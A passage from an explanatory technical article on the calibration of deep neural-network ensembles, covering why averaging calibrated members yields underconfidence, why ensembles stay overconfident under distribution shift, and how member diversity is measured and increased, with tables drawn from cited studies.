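Such differences can spoil calibration without changing the signed gap. Suppose that two networks always predict "dog". One looks at the ears and the other at the tail, and each gives 0.9 if its feature is clear and 0.7 if it is not. The four combinations are equally common:

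| Clear features | Share of images | True share of dogs | Ensemble's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| One of the two | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Each network is calibrated. When the ears are clear, the tail is also clear in half of the images, so the share of dogs is (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. When the ears are unclear, it is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. But the ensemble is underconfident by 0.1 when both the ears and the tail are clear, and overconfident by 0.1 when both are unclear. The signed gap is zero because these errors cancel, but the ECE is 0.05 and DC is −0.01.

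Together, the two networks have more information than either has alone, but averaging their predictions does not make full use of it. When both features are clear, a confidence of 1.0 is justified, but each network gives 0.9, so their average is also 0.9. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, describe calibration as relative to the information a prediction retains and note that averaging perfectly calibrated classifiers does not generally preserve calibration.

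Wu and Gales demonstrate this in a simulation with a million samples, four classes and ten members. For each member, they paired the samples at random and used the average of the true probabilities in each pair as the member's prediction for both samples. Every member was calibrated by construction, but the ensemble was not.

Wu and Gales prove that if each member's average probability for every class matches how often that class occurs, the ensemble's does too. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call this property *global balance* and point out that it is strictly weaker than calibration. An ensemble that predicts the right total number of dogs and cats may still be badly underconfident about individual images, so checking only for global balance can miss the problem.

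Statisticians knew much of this before deep ensembles existed, because forecasters have long averaged probabilities, a method called the *linear pool*. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Hora with a 2004 proof that a linear pool of two different calibrated density forecasts is always uncalibrated. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Hora also showed that averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident.

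### The same networks with and without calibrated members

Rahaman and Thiery tested both halves of this account on the same networks. They trained ResNets on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images and averaged the networks' predictions in two ways, once with the members' original confidences and once after giving each member its own temperature, fitted on held-out images. The last column below is not from their results and contains estimates inferred from the accuracy and the ECE.

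| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Inferred average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original members | 70.8% | 9.8% | about 80.6% |
| Ensemble of original members | 78.4% | 5.9% | about 72.5% |
| Temperature-scaled members | 70.8% | 2.1% | 68.7% to 72.9% |
| Ensemble of temperature-scaled members | 78.4% | 13.2% | about 65.2% |

Averaging raised accuracy by 7.6 points in both versions. It lowered ECE from 9.8% to 5.9% when the members were overconfident, but raised ECE from 2.1% to 13.2% when they were nearly calibrated.

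ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so the average confidences have to be inferred. Rahaman and Thiery describe the original members as overconfident. If nearly all their bins were overconfident, their average confidence was about 80.6%, the sum of their 70.8% accuracy and 9.8% ECE. The ensemble's ECE of 5.9% is compatible with an average confidence of about 72.5% or 84.3%, depending on the direction of the error. An ensemble cannot be more confident than its average member, which rules out 84.3%. The same argument rules out 91.6% for the other ensemble and leaves 65.2%.

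These estimates assume that the errors in each row are mostly in the same direction. If overconfident and underconfident bins partly cancelled, the true confidences would be closer to the accuracies. This is probably a minor problem, because *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports signed and unsigned calibration errors for many models, and their sizes are usually very close. Rahaman and Thiery provide independent evidence of underconfidence. When they fitted a temperature after averaging, the best value was below 1 in all their experiments, so the averaged predictions needed sharpening.

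With the inferred values, the accounting identity gives:

- Original members: 9.8 − 8.1 − 7.6 = −5.9 points
- Temperature-scaled members, taking their signed gap as zero: 0 − 5.6 − 7.6 = −13.2 points

The lower ECE of the first ensemble therefore does not show that the direction of miscalibration changed. Averaging replaced the members' overconfidence with a smaller amount of underconfidence.

The Brier scores fit this explanation. Averaging improves the Brier score by an amount equal to the members' disagreement, as in the two-class table above. The improvement was 0.103 for the original members (from 0.411 to 0.308) and 0.065 for the temperature-scaled ones (from 0.396 to 0.331). The scaled members therefore disagreed less, presumably because scaling had flattened their predictions, but they had almost no overconfidence to offset the drop in confidence from averaging. Their ensemble still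 had a better Brier score and NLL than they did, despite its much worse ECE.

### Other networks and other data

Wu and Gales found the same pattern when they compared four network designs on CIFAR-100, with ten members in each ensemble. They trained on 45,000 images and kept 5,000 for fitting temperatures. These are the results without temperature scaling:

| Design | Member accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Member ECE | Ensemble ECE |
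|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.12% | 49.20% | 2.86% | 11.55% |
| DenseNet-100 | 76.00% | 81.32% | 11.72% | 2.54% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.87% | 82.69% | 9.41% | 1.58% |
| Wide ResNet | 80.06% | 83.45% | 4.76% | 3.22% |

LeNet, a small early design, was already close to calibrated without recalibration. Its ensemble must be underconfident, since an overconfident one with the same ECE would have a confidence of about 60.8%. The members' average confidence, which the ensemble's confidence cannot exceed, was at most 45.0%. On CIFAR-10, averaging LeNets also raised the ECE, from 2.09% to 9.18%.

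The DenseNets were very overconfident, and averaging removed nearly all of their calibration error. The Wide ResNet was in between, with an ensemble ECE only about a third lower than its members'. The same reasoning about the limit on confidence indicates that its remaining error is mostly underconfidence. Whether averaging improved calibration therefore depended on how overconfident the members were, not on how much accuracy the ensemble gained. LeNet gained the most accuracy, but it was the only model whose ECE increased.

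The effect also occurs outside image classification. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained three ensembles of 100 networks to predict which of four classes, from La Niña to El Niño, would occur in climate simulations up to 24 months ahead. Most of the networks were well calibrated. Each ensemble was still fairly well calibrated, but it had a worse ECE than almost all of its members because it was underconfident, mainly in short-range forecasts. They explain this the same way, saying that averaging makes the forecasts more accurate but prevents their confidence from rising to match. They found the result surprising because deep ensembles are commonly thought to improve calibration. That view comes largely from tests with overconfident members.

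### Can a calibrated ensemble of calibrated members be more accurate?

Wu and Gales prove that if an ensemble and all its members are calibrated, the ensemble is no more accurate than its members are on average. "Calibrated" here means only that average confidence over the whole test set equals accuracy.

The proof uses the accounting identity, which implies that the fall in confidence and the gain in accuracy add up to zero when both signed gaps are zero. The fall in confidence cannot be negative, so the gain in accuracy cannot be positive.

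An ensemble of calibrated members can still be useful. Ensembles of separately trained networks are usually more accurate than their members, so the theorem's conditions cannot all hold for them. If the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, it must be underconfident by at least the gain in accuracy. For the temperature-scaled ResNets, the gain of 7.6 points accounts for more than half of the 13.2 points of underconfidence.

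The theorem also requires the ensemble's confidence to be a plain or weighted average of the members' probabilities. Fitting a temperature after averaging can raise confidence above the members' average, so the corrected ensemble can be both calibrated and more accurate.

Wu and Gales also consider a stricter limit, which applies to accuracy separately at each confidence level. It requires the members and the ensemble to assign the same images to the same level. Separately trained networks seldom do this, since one may give an image a confidence of 0.9 and another 0.6. Wu and Gales therefore accept that the stricter limit does not hold in general, and they leave open the theoretical question of whether members should be calibrated.

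Another reason the conditions rarely hold is that members calibrated on one kind of data may not be calibrated on another. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) gave each of three language models its own temperature and averaged their predictions for Reddit posts on four mental-health topics. On posts from the same collection, the ensemble was underconfident, and the best temperature after averaging was 0.886. On a separate collection of Reddit posts by other authors, the same kind of average was overconfident and needed a temperature above 1. By the accounting identity, the members' overconfidence on the new posts must have been larger than the fall in confidence and the gain in accuracy from averaging combined.

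## Why networks and their ensembles stay overconfident on shifted data

Ordinary training keeps raising a network's confidence on examples it already classifies correctly, and no term in the usual loss lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Averaging several networks lowers confidence only on images where they predict different classes. Networks trained on the same images make many of the same mistakes, so an ensemble usually remains overconfident when the shift is strong.

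### How training inflates confidence

Training usually minimises NLL on the training examples. With two classes, the loss on one example depends only on its *margin* m, the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

The loss falls as the margin m grows but never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, all the margins are positive, so doubling all the logits lowers the loss on every example without changing any prediction. Guo and colleagues gave this as an explanation for overconfidence, since large networks can classify almost all their training examples correctly and then reduce the loss further by becoming more confident.

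On test images, higher confidence has a cost, because some predictions are wrong. Consider a network that is right on every training image and on 90% of test images. Suppose that every margin has the same size and is negative for the mistakes:

| Size of margin | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

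Training pushes the margin towards the largest value in the table, but the test loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, where confidence equals the accuracy of 0.9.

Guo and colleagues saw the same split when they trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Test error and test NLL both dropped when they cut the learning rate after 250 epochs. During the rest of training, the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, but the NLL rose again, so the network was becoming less well calibrated even as its accuracy improved.

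Guo and colleagues also found that ECE grew with the depth and width of a ResNet. Batch normalization, which standardises the signals inside a network, made the ECE of a six-layer network worse even though its accuracy improved slightly. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim that these factors cause miscalibration, and their results are for the networks of 2017.

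Large margins also make confidence less sensitive to image corruption. If noise halves a margin of 8, confidence falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982, whereas halving a margin of 2 lowers it from 0.881 to 0.731. The same noise can cause the network to misclassify other images, and ordinary training does nothing to keep confidence low on those, because the loss is never computed on noisy images.

### Confidence far from the training data

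Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network becomes more confident as inputs move away from its training data. Its units are *ReLUs*, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ray from the origin eventually enters an unbounded region and stays there. From that point on, the differences between the logits change linearly with distance along the ray.

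Suppose there are only two classes and the margin between them in this outer region is 0.3 times the distance. Confidence is then 0.574 at a distance of 1, 0.953 at 10 and 0.9999 at 30. The theorem is that confidence in some class approaches 1 in almost every direction, provided only that no two classes have identical weights in the outer region. A normally trained network almost always meets this condition. Temperature scaling only moves the effect farther out. With T = 2, the network in the example reaches 0.953 at a distance of 20 instead of 10.

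Some other designs avoid high confidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only to inputs near one training example. Hein and colleagues proved that far from the data, this network's confidence approaches 1/K, an even split across the K classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class also prevents the problem. In a ReLU network, the extra class becomes more probable than the original ones as inputs move far from the data.

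The theorem implies that each member of an ensemble of ordinary ReLU networks eventually gives almost all its probability to one class. The ensemble's probability for a class is then the share of members that predict it. If all members predict the same class, the ensemble's confidence is as high as theirs.

Pixel values are bounded, so no image can be infinitely far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem still shows that a standard network is not guaranteed to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but experiments are needed to measure how confident a network is on, for example, a foggy photograph.

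### The 2019 comparison of methods under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration under distribution shift. They trained networks on images, text and online advertising data, and tested them under shifts of increasring strength. For images, they trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, and tested each on 16 types of corruption at five severities, or 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

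They tested a single network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of ten members and *variational inference*, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of one value. They also tested versions of dropout and variational inference that affect only the last layer. The table gives the ECE over the corrupted sets. A quarter of the sets had an ECE above the upper quartile.

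| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
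| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method's calibration worsened as the corruption became more severe. Deep ensembles were the best calibrated under strong corruption. Their upper-quartile calibration error was less than half that of a single network on CIFAR-10 and about a third on ImageNet. Five members gave most of this benefit, although ensembles of up to 50 were slightly better.

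Ensembles did not have this lead under mild corruption. Their lower-quartile ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.031, compared with 0.021 for dropout and 0.022 for temperature scaling. One possible reason is that averaging had already made the ensembles underconfident on nearly clean images, but these figures cannot confirm this because ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

Which method did best also depended on the data. On handwritten digits that were rotated or moved sideways, variational inference did best. On the advertising data, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing categories, such as product codes, with random ones. The median ECE was 0.100 for the ensemble, 0.097 for a single network and 0.085 for dropout. The ensemble's advantage there was in accuracy rather than calibration, since it still ranked the advertisements better than the other methods did under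 most levels of shift.

### Newer architectures and pretraining

Guo and colleagues studied networks that are now old, as did Ovadia and colleagues. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Calibration still tended to worsen as the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe, but more slowly for two newer designs, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers. Larger networks tended to be better calibrated under shift than smaller ones of the same family, the opposite of the trend Guo and colleagues found on clean data.

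Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on clean data usually did not carry over to shifted data, whereas Minderer and colleagues found that it often did. The results are compatible because the earlier study compared different methods on the same architecture and the later study compared architectures.

*Pretraining* means training a network on a large general collection of images before adapting it to the task. Minderer and colleagues found that the amount of pretraining had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, one ResNet had an ECE of 0.0185 on clean ImageNet whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

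More recent pretrained networks can start out underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that all three they tested, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on clean ImageNet. Corruption reduced their accuracy more than their confidence, as it does for other networks, but because their confidence started below their accuracy, the gap narrowed and the ECE fell. Corruption made three older designs, which were already overconfident, extremely overconfident.

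This advantage disappeared when Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to photographs of skin lesions. When they corrupted the images, the ECE again rose with the error rate. They suspect that pretraining on huge numbers of similar images explains the good results on ImageNet, but they did not separate its effect from the effects of architecture and training method. Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the older designs had also been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also reports severe miscalibration in networks pretrained on satellite images, with an ECE of 0.400 at the third level of simulated cloud.

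### Shared mistakes

Averaging removes no confidence when all members choose the same class, even if that class is wrong. Here is an invented set of noisy images:

| Members' predictions | Share of images | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy | Contribution to signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the right class | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.025 |
| All choose the same wrong class | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.00 | +0.225 |
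| Members disagree | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.025 |
| All images | 1.00 | 0.825 | 0.60 | +0.225 |

The ensemble is close to calibrated on inputs where its members disagree. Almost all of its overconfidence comes from inputs where they all give the same wrong answer, and adding more members that make the same mistakes would not reduce it.

Such shared mistakes are common. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compares pairs of image classifiers by the share of test images that only one of them classifies correctly. This share was smallest for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, as the members of a deep ensemble do. It grew as the training methods became less alike and was largest for networks trained on different datasets.

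One reason is that networks trained on the same images pick up the same cues. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, every member may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and all of them may then mistake a sheep in a meadow for a cow. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) supports this explanation. It found that pairs of networks with more internal features in common generally made more of the same mistakes, far more than chance would produce.

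Even separately developed models can share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 language models answered multiple-choice questions about law. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. This experiment counted votes instead of averaging probabilities, and it mixed stronger and weaker models, so it is only an analogy for a deep ensemble. But it shows that agreement can be weak evidence of correctness when models share errors.

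### Does disagreement grow enough under shift?

Members do disagree more on shifted images, and researchers have often given this as the reason why ensembles are less overconfident there. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement grows by more than the members' own uncertainty would lead one to expect. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as

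U = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²,

which is zero if one class has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. With this measure, the ensemble's uncertainty is an exact sum:

U(ensemble) = average U(members) + diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. If two members give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30. The variance is 0.09 for each of the two classes, so diversity is 0.18. Adding the average uncertainty and the diversity gives 0.48, which is also the uncertainty of the averaged prediction (0.6 and 0.4).

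Abe and colleagues measured both terms for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. Diversity was higher on shifted images than on clean ones, but it was nearly the same for shifted and clean images on which the members were equally uncertain. So when each member is confident about a shifted image, the members disagree about as little as they would on a clean one. Disagreement gives no additional warning about these images, on which overconfidence is most dangerous.

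They also found that, under shift, an ensemble was about as accurate and well calibrated as would be expected of a single network with the same results on clean data. A large enough single network could match the ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues found that networks with twice as many filters were no better under medium and strong shift, which seems to conflict with this. But doubling the filters may not have improved those networks enough on clean data to match the ensemble.

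### When disagreement equals error

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same architecture twice on the same images, with different random starting weights or a different order of examples. On clean data, the share of test images on which the two networks chose different classes was often close to the error rate of either one. When this holds, disagreement between ensemble members can be used to estimate their error rate without labels.

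The two rates are provably equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. The ensemble here consists of all the networks that the training procedure could produce, and its probability for a class is the share of those networks that choose it. "Calibrated" means that every class, including those the ensemble does not predict, is correct as often as its probability implies.

The proof for two classes is short. Take all the images on which a share q of the networks chooses class A.

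- Two randomly chosen networks disagree if one chooses A and the other B. The probability of this is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
- Because the ensemble is calibrated, A is correct on a share q of these images, and a random network gets those wrong with probability 1 − q. B is correct on the rest, and a random network gets those wrong with probability q. The expected error is again q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

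For q = 0.8, both rates are 0.32. The error rate is for an average member. The ensemble would predict A and be wrong on only 20% of these images.

If the ensemble is not calibrated, the difference between the two rates can be no larger than its calibration error, summed over all classes. Jiang and colleagues checked this with ResNets trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| What differed between the networks | Error | Disagreement |
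|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the examples only | 0.335 | 0.302 |
| Training images only | 0.341 | 0.354 |

Networks trained on the same images disagreed with each other slightly less often than they were wrong, as one would expect if they share mistakes. This gap did not appear among networks trained on separate sets of images.

### Why the equality can fail under shift

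The theorem holds for any test distribution on which the ensemble is calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this condition makes the method circular. Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the published version of their paper.

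Kirsch and Gal also give a simpler proof that makes the theorem less surprising. The expected disagreement between two members equals the error rate implied by the ensemble's probabilities. That rate is correct by definition if the ensemble is calibrated, but too low if it is overconfident, so two members of an overconfident ensemble will tend to disagree less often than they are wrong.

They trained 25 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. They first measured calibration error on the images where the ensemble's members agreed most, then gradually added images with more disagreement. The error rose as they added these images, even on CIFAR-10, and was higher overall on CINIC-10. The guarantee is therefore weakest on uncertain and shifted images, where people would most want it.

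Disagreement can still be a useful signal under shift. In Kirsch and Gal's test, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, although calibration error does not explain this relationship. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs. These results support using disagreement to detect a rise in error, but not relying on it to estimate the error rate on an unfamiliar kind of data.

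### How far averaging lowers confidence under severe corruption

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that show how much overconfidence remains after averaging. The networks were 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. Each ensemble had four members, and dropout used four random runs. The results are averages over five random seeds. The confidence column is not from the paper, but is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which assumes that nearly all the bins are overconfident.

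| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Inferred average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.558 | 0.323 | about 0.881 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.547 | 0.308 | about 0.855 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.578 | 0.251 | about 0.829 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.575 | 0.206 | about 0.781 |

The deep ensemble's confidence was about 10 percentage points lower than the single network's and its accuracy was 1.7 points higher, which together account for the fall in ECE from 0.323 to 0.206. To be calibrated at the same accuracy, the ensemble would have to lower its confidence from 0.781 to 0.575, about twice the reduction already achieved. On clean data the same ensemble had an ECE of only 0.007, so testing on clean data alone would not have revealed the problem.

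Zamyatin and colleagues also measured disagreement between members using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD), which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. *Entropy* is the average of −log p under the predicted probabilities. It is zero for a certain prediction and larger for a more spread-out one. The JSD is zero when all members give the same probabilities. With four members, its maximum is log 4, or about 1.386, which it reaches when each member is certain of a different class.

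| Method | JSD on clean data | JSD at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 |

The deep ensemble's disagreement grew almost fivefold under corruption, but remained far below the maximum although more than 40% of its predictions were wrong.

Averaging may explain only part of the 10-point fall in confidence. At severity 5, the ensemble's entropy was 0.593. Subtracting the JSD of 0.176 leaves an average entropy of 0.417 for its members, compared with 0.327 for the single network. The members thus seem to have been somewhat less certain than the single network before averaging.

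### BatchEnsemble as a single network

BatchEnsemble barely differed from the single network in accuracy or calibration, and its members hardly disagreed. To examine this, Zamyatin and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits. The BatchEnsemble members chose the same class on almost every image, including damaged digits and pictures of clothing. Their weights also pointed in almost the same direction, while those of the deep ensemble's members pointed in very different directions.

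BatchEnsemble's design limits how much its members can differ, because no member can change individual weights independently. Zamyatin and colleagues prove that the combinations of weights a BatchEnsemble can represent are a vanishingly small part of those a deep ensemble can. The measurements suggest that the trained members behaved alike in these tests, though the proof alone does not show that they must.

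BatchEnsemble also reduced training time less than it reduced the number of parameters. It had 11.2 million parameters, compared with 44.7 million for the deep ensemble, but took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network. Most of the extra time over a single network came from showing every training image to every member.

The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results with wider and deeper networks, trained for 250 to 375 passes through the data. Zamyatin and colleagues used smaller networks and only 75 passes, and they attribute most of the discrepancy to these differences. They suspect that much of the originally reported gain came from the larger networks and not from ensembling. The original experiments did not measure disagreement between members, so it is unknown whether the members of a larger BatchEnsemble trained for longer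 would differ more.

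## What diversity between members is, and whether more of it helps

Averaging can correct a mistake only if some members do not make it. Training members to differ more can therefore help, but the changes that make them differ often make them less accurate. Adding diversity has brought modest gains in some experiments and losses in others, especially with large networks.

### Three measures of diversity

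The simplest measure of diversity is the *disagreement rate*, the share of inputs on which two members choose different classes, averaged over all pairs of members. Unlike the disagreement rate, the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes, reflects how confident the members are.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), introduced in the previous section, is the entropy of the ensemble's prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions (*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, 2026). In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) note that the JSD also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members' predictions from the ensemble's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

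The measures usually rise and fall together, but they can rank ensembles differently. Here are three invented ensembles with two members and two classes, A and B. Each ensemble's probabilities stay the same from image to image.

| Members' probabilities for A | Disagreement rate | Variance | JSD | Fall in confidence from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.69 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.102 | 0 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.20 |
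| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The top ensemble is the most diverse by JSD, because JSD gives extra weight to differences near 0 and 1. The middle ensemble is the most diverse by variance. The lower two are equally diverse by disagreement rate, and the top one has no diversity by that measure.

The members of the ensemble with the highest JSD choose the same class, so averaging leaves its confidence unchanged. An ensemble with a higher JSD is therefore not necessarily less overconfident.

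The disagreement rate also depends on accuracy. If two networks are each right with probability a, make independent errors and spread them evenly over C classes, they disagree on a share

2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² × (C − 2)/(C − 1)

of the images. With ten classes, this is 19% for two networks that are 90% accurate and 62% for two that are 60% accurate. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore divide the disagreement rate by the error rate. That gives 1.89 and 1.56, which are closer but still not equal.

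Ignoring the members' accuracy can reverse the conclusion about whether diversity helps. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examines groups of three language models that vote on answers. One of its diversity measures is the share of questions that two models do not both answer correctly, which tends to be higher when the models are weak. This measure's correlations with the gain from voting ranged from −0.675 to −0.425, but after controlling for the best model's accuracy and the average accuracy, they ranged from 0.006 to 0.324.

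### How diversity lowers the loss

For one image, let pₘ be the probability that member m gives to the true class and p̄ the average of these probabilities. The ensemble's NLL is −log p̄. Adding and subtracting the members' average NLL gives

−log p̄ = −(1/M) Σₘ log pₘ − [log p̄ − (1/M) Σₘ log pₘ].

The ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss minus a diversity term, the part in square brackets. This term is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the pₘ to their geometric mean. It is never negative, because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers, and it is zero only if all members give the true class the same probability.

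| Members' probabilities for the true class | Average member NLL | Diversity term | Ensemble NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.655 | 0.144 | 0.511 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |

Two identical members at 0.6 do exactly as well as the diverse pair, and two identical members at 0.7 do better. Extra diversity lowers the ensemble's loss only if the diversity term grows by more than the members' average loss does.

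This term depends on which class is true, as Fredsgaard and Schmidt point out. If the other class were the true one in the first row, the members would give it probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, and the term would be 0.413 instead of 0.144. The JSD is 0.205 either way. Measures that need no labels can therefore only approximate the diversity that lowers NLL. For the Brier score, the matching term is the variance, which does not depend on the label.

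The formula also implies that the best training settings for one network may not be the best for an ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested this by choosing the weight decay that minimised either a single member's NLL or the ensemble's. An ensemble of four Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 did best with less weight decay than a single member did. Using the lower value reduced the ensemble's ECE from 0.009 to 0.006 and its NLL from 0.129 to 0.127, while its error rate hardly changed.

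Results on other kinds of data were mixed. On a table of forest measurements, the error rate fell from 3.31% to 3.16%, but the ECE rose from 0.001 to 0.004. On news texts, both criteria picked the same weight decay. All these tests used clean data.

### Where ordinary deep ensembles get their diversity

Many settings of a network's weights fit the training images about equally well, and the random starting weights influence which one training reaches. Fort and colleagues studied this with three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and with ResNets on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

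Copies of a network saved at different points in one training run had similar weights and mostly predicted the same classes. Networks from separate runs had weight vectors almost at right angles to each other, and their predictions differed much more often.

They then made variants of a trained network by switching off random units or moving its weights in various ways. The variants kept making similar predictions, even when the weights had moved far. For a given accuracy, separately trained networks differed more from each other than the variants did from the original. This gap was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

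Fort and colleagues also measured JSD on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It was highest for separately trained networks, and the gap between them and the others widened under corruption. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, JSD was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for copies from one run and at most 0.155 for the variants. Fort and colleagues think this greater diversity explains why deep ensembles did better than other methods in the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues.

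Networks also differ because they see the training examples in different orders. Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights mattered more, although Jiang and colleagues measured almost the same disagreement whether the starting weights or the order varied. Sharing weights between members can remove most of this diversity. For example, Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members of BatchEnsemble, which share weights, were nearly identical.

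### Ways to add more

Petrulionyte (2021), in *Improving Deep Ensembles for Better Deep Uncertainty Quantification*, separates methods that vary the set-up before training from methods that reward differences during training. The main options are:

- Different hyperparameters: members train with different settings, such as the amount of weight decay or label smoothing.
- Different architectures: members have different layers or connections.
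- Different data: members train on different subsets, as in bagging, or on different augmentations, as Stickland and Murray proposed.
- Penalties on agreement: an extra term in the loss pushes members' predictions apart.

Training members on different subsets of the data usually harms the ensemble, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found with bagging. Tests of varied architectures need a careful control. Petrulionyte describes a study that trained a large pool of networks with different architectures and picked the best combination. This beat an ordinary ensemble, but picking from an equally large pool with a single architecture also did, by a smaller margin, so part of the gain came from the selection.

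One common penalty, *negative correlation learning*, lowers each member's loss by λ times the squared distance between that member's prediction and the ensemble's average, so a larger λ rewards differences more strongly. Petrulionyte tested this penalty and a similar one on ensembles of five LeNets that classified handwritten digits. On rotated and shifted digits, both improved ECE, NLL and the Brier score compared with an ordinary ensemble.

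However, those results used the λ that worked best on the shifted test images. When λ was chosen on clean images, the improvement did not reliably remain, so it may be hard to get in practice. The penalties also made at least one calibration measure slightly worse on clean digits.

### Evidence for adding diversity

*Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, by Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), combined networks that differed in both hyperparameters and starting weights. They trained 100 networks with random settings for weight decay and label smoothing, then built a small ensemble by repeatedly adding the network that most improved the score on held-out data. They retrained each selected setting from several random starts and selected again from this new pool. For comparison, the ordinary deep ensemble used the single best setting from the same search.

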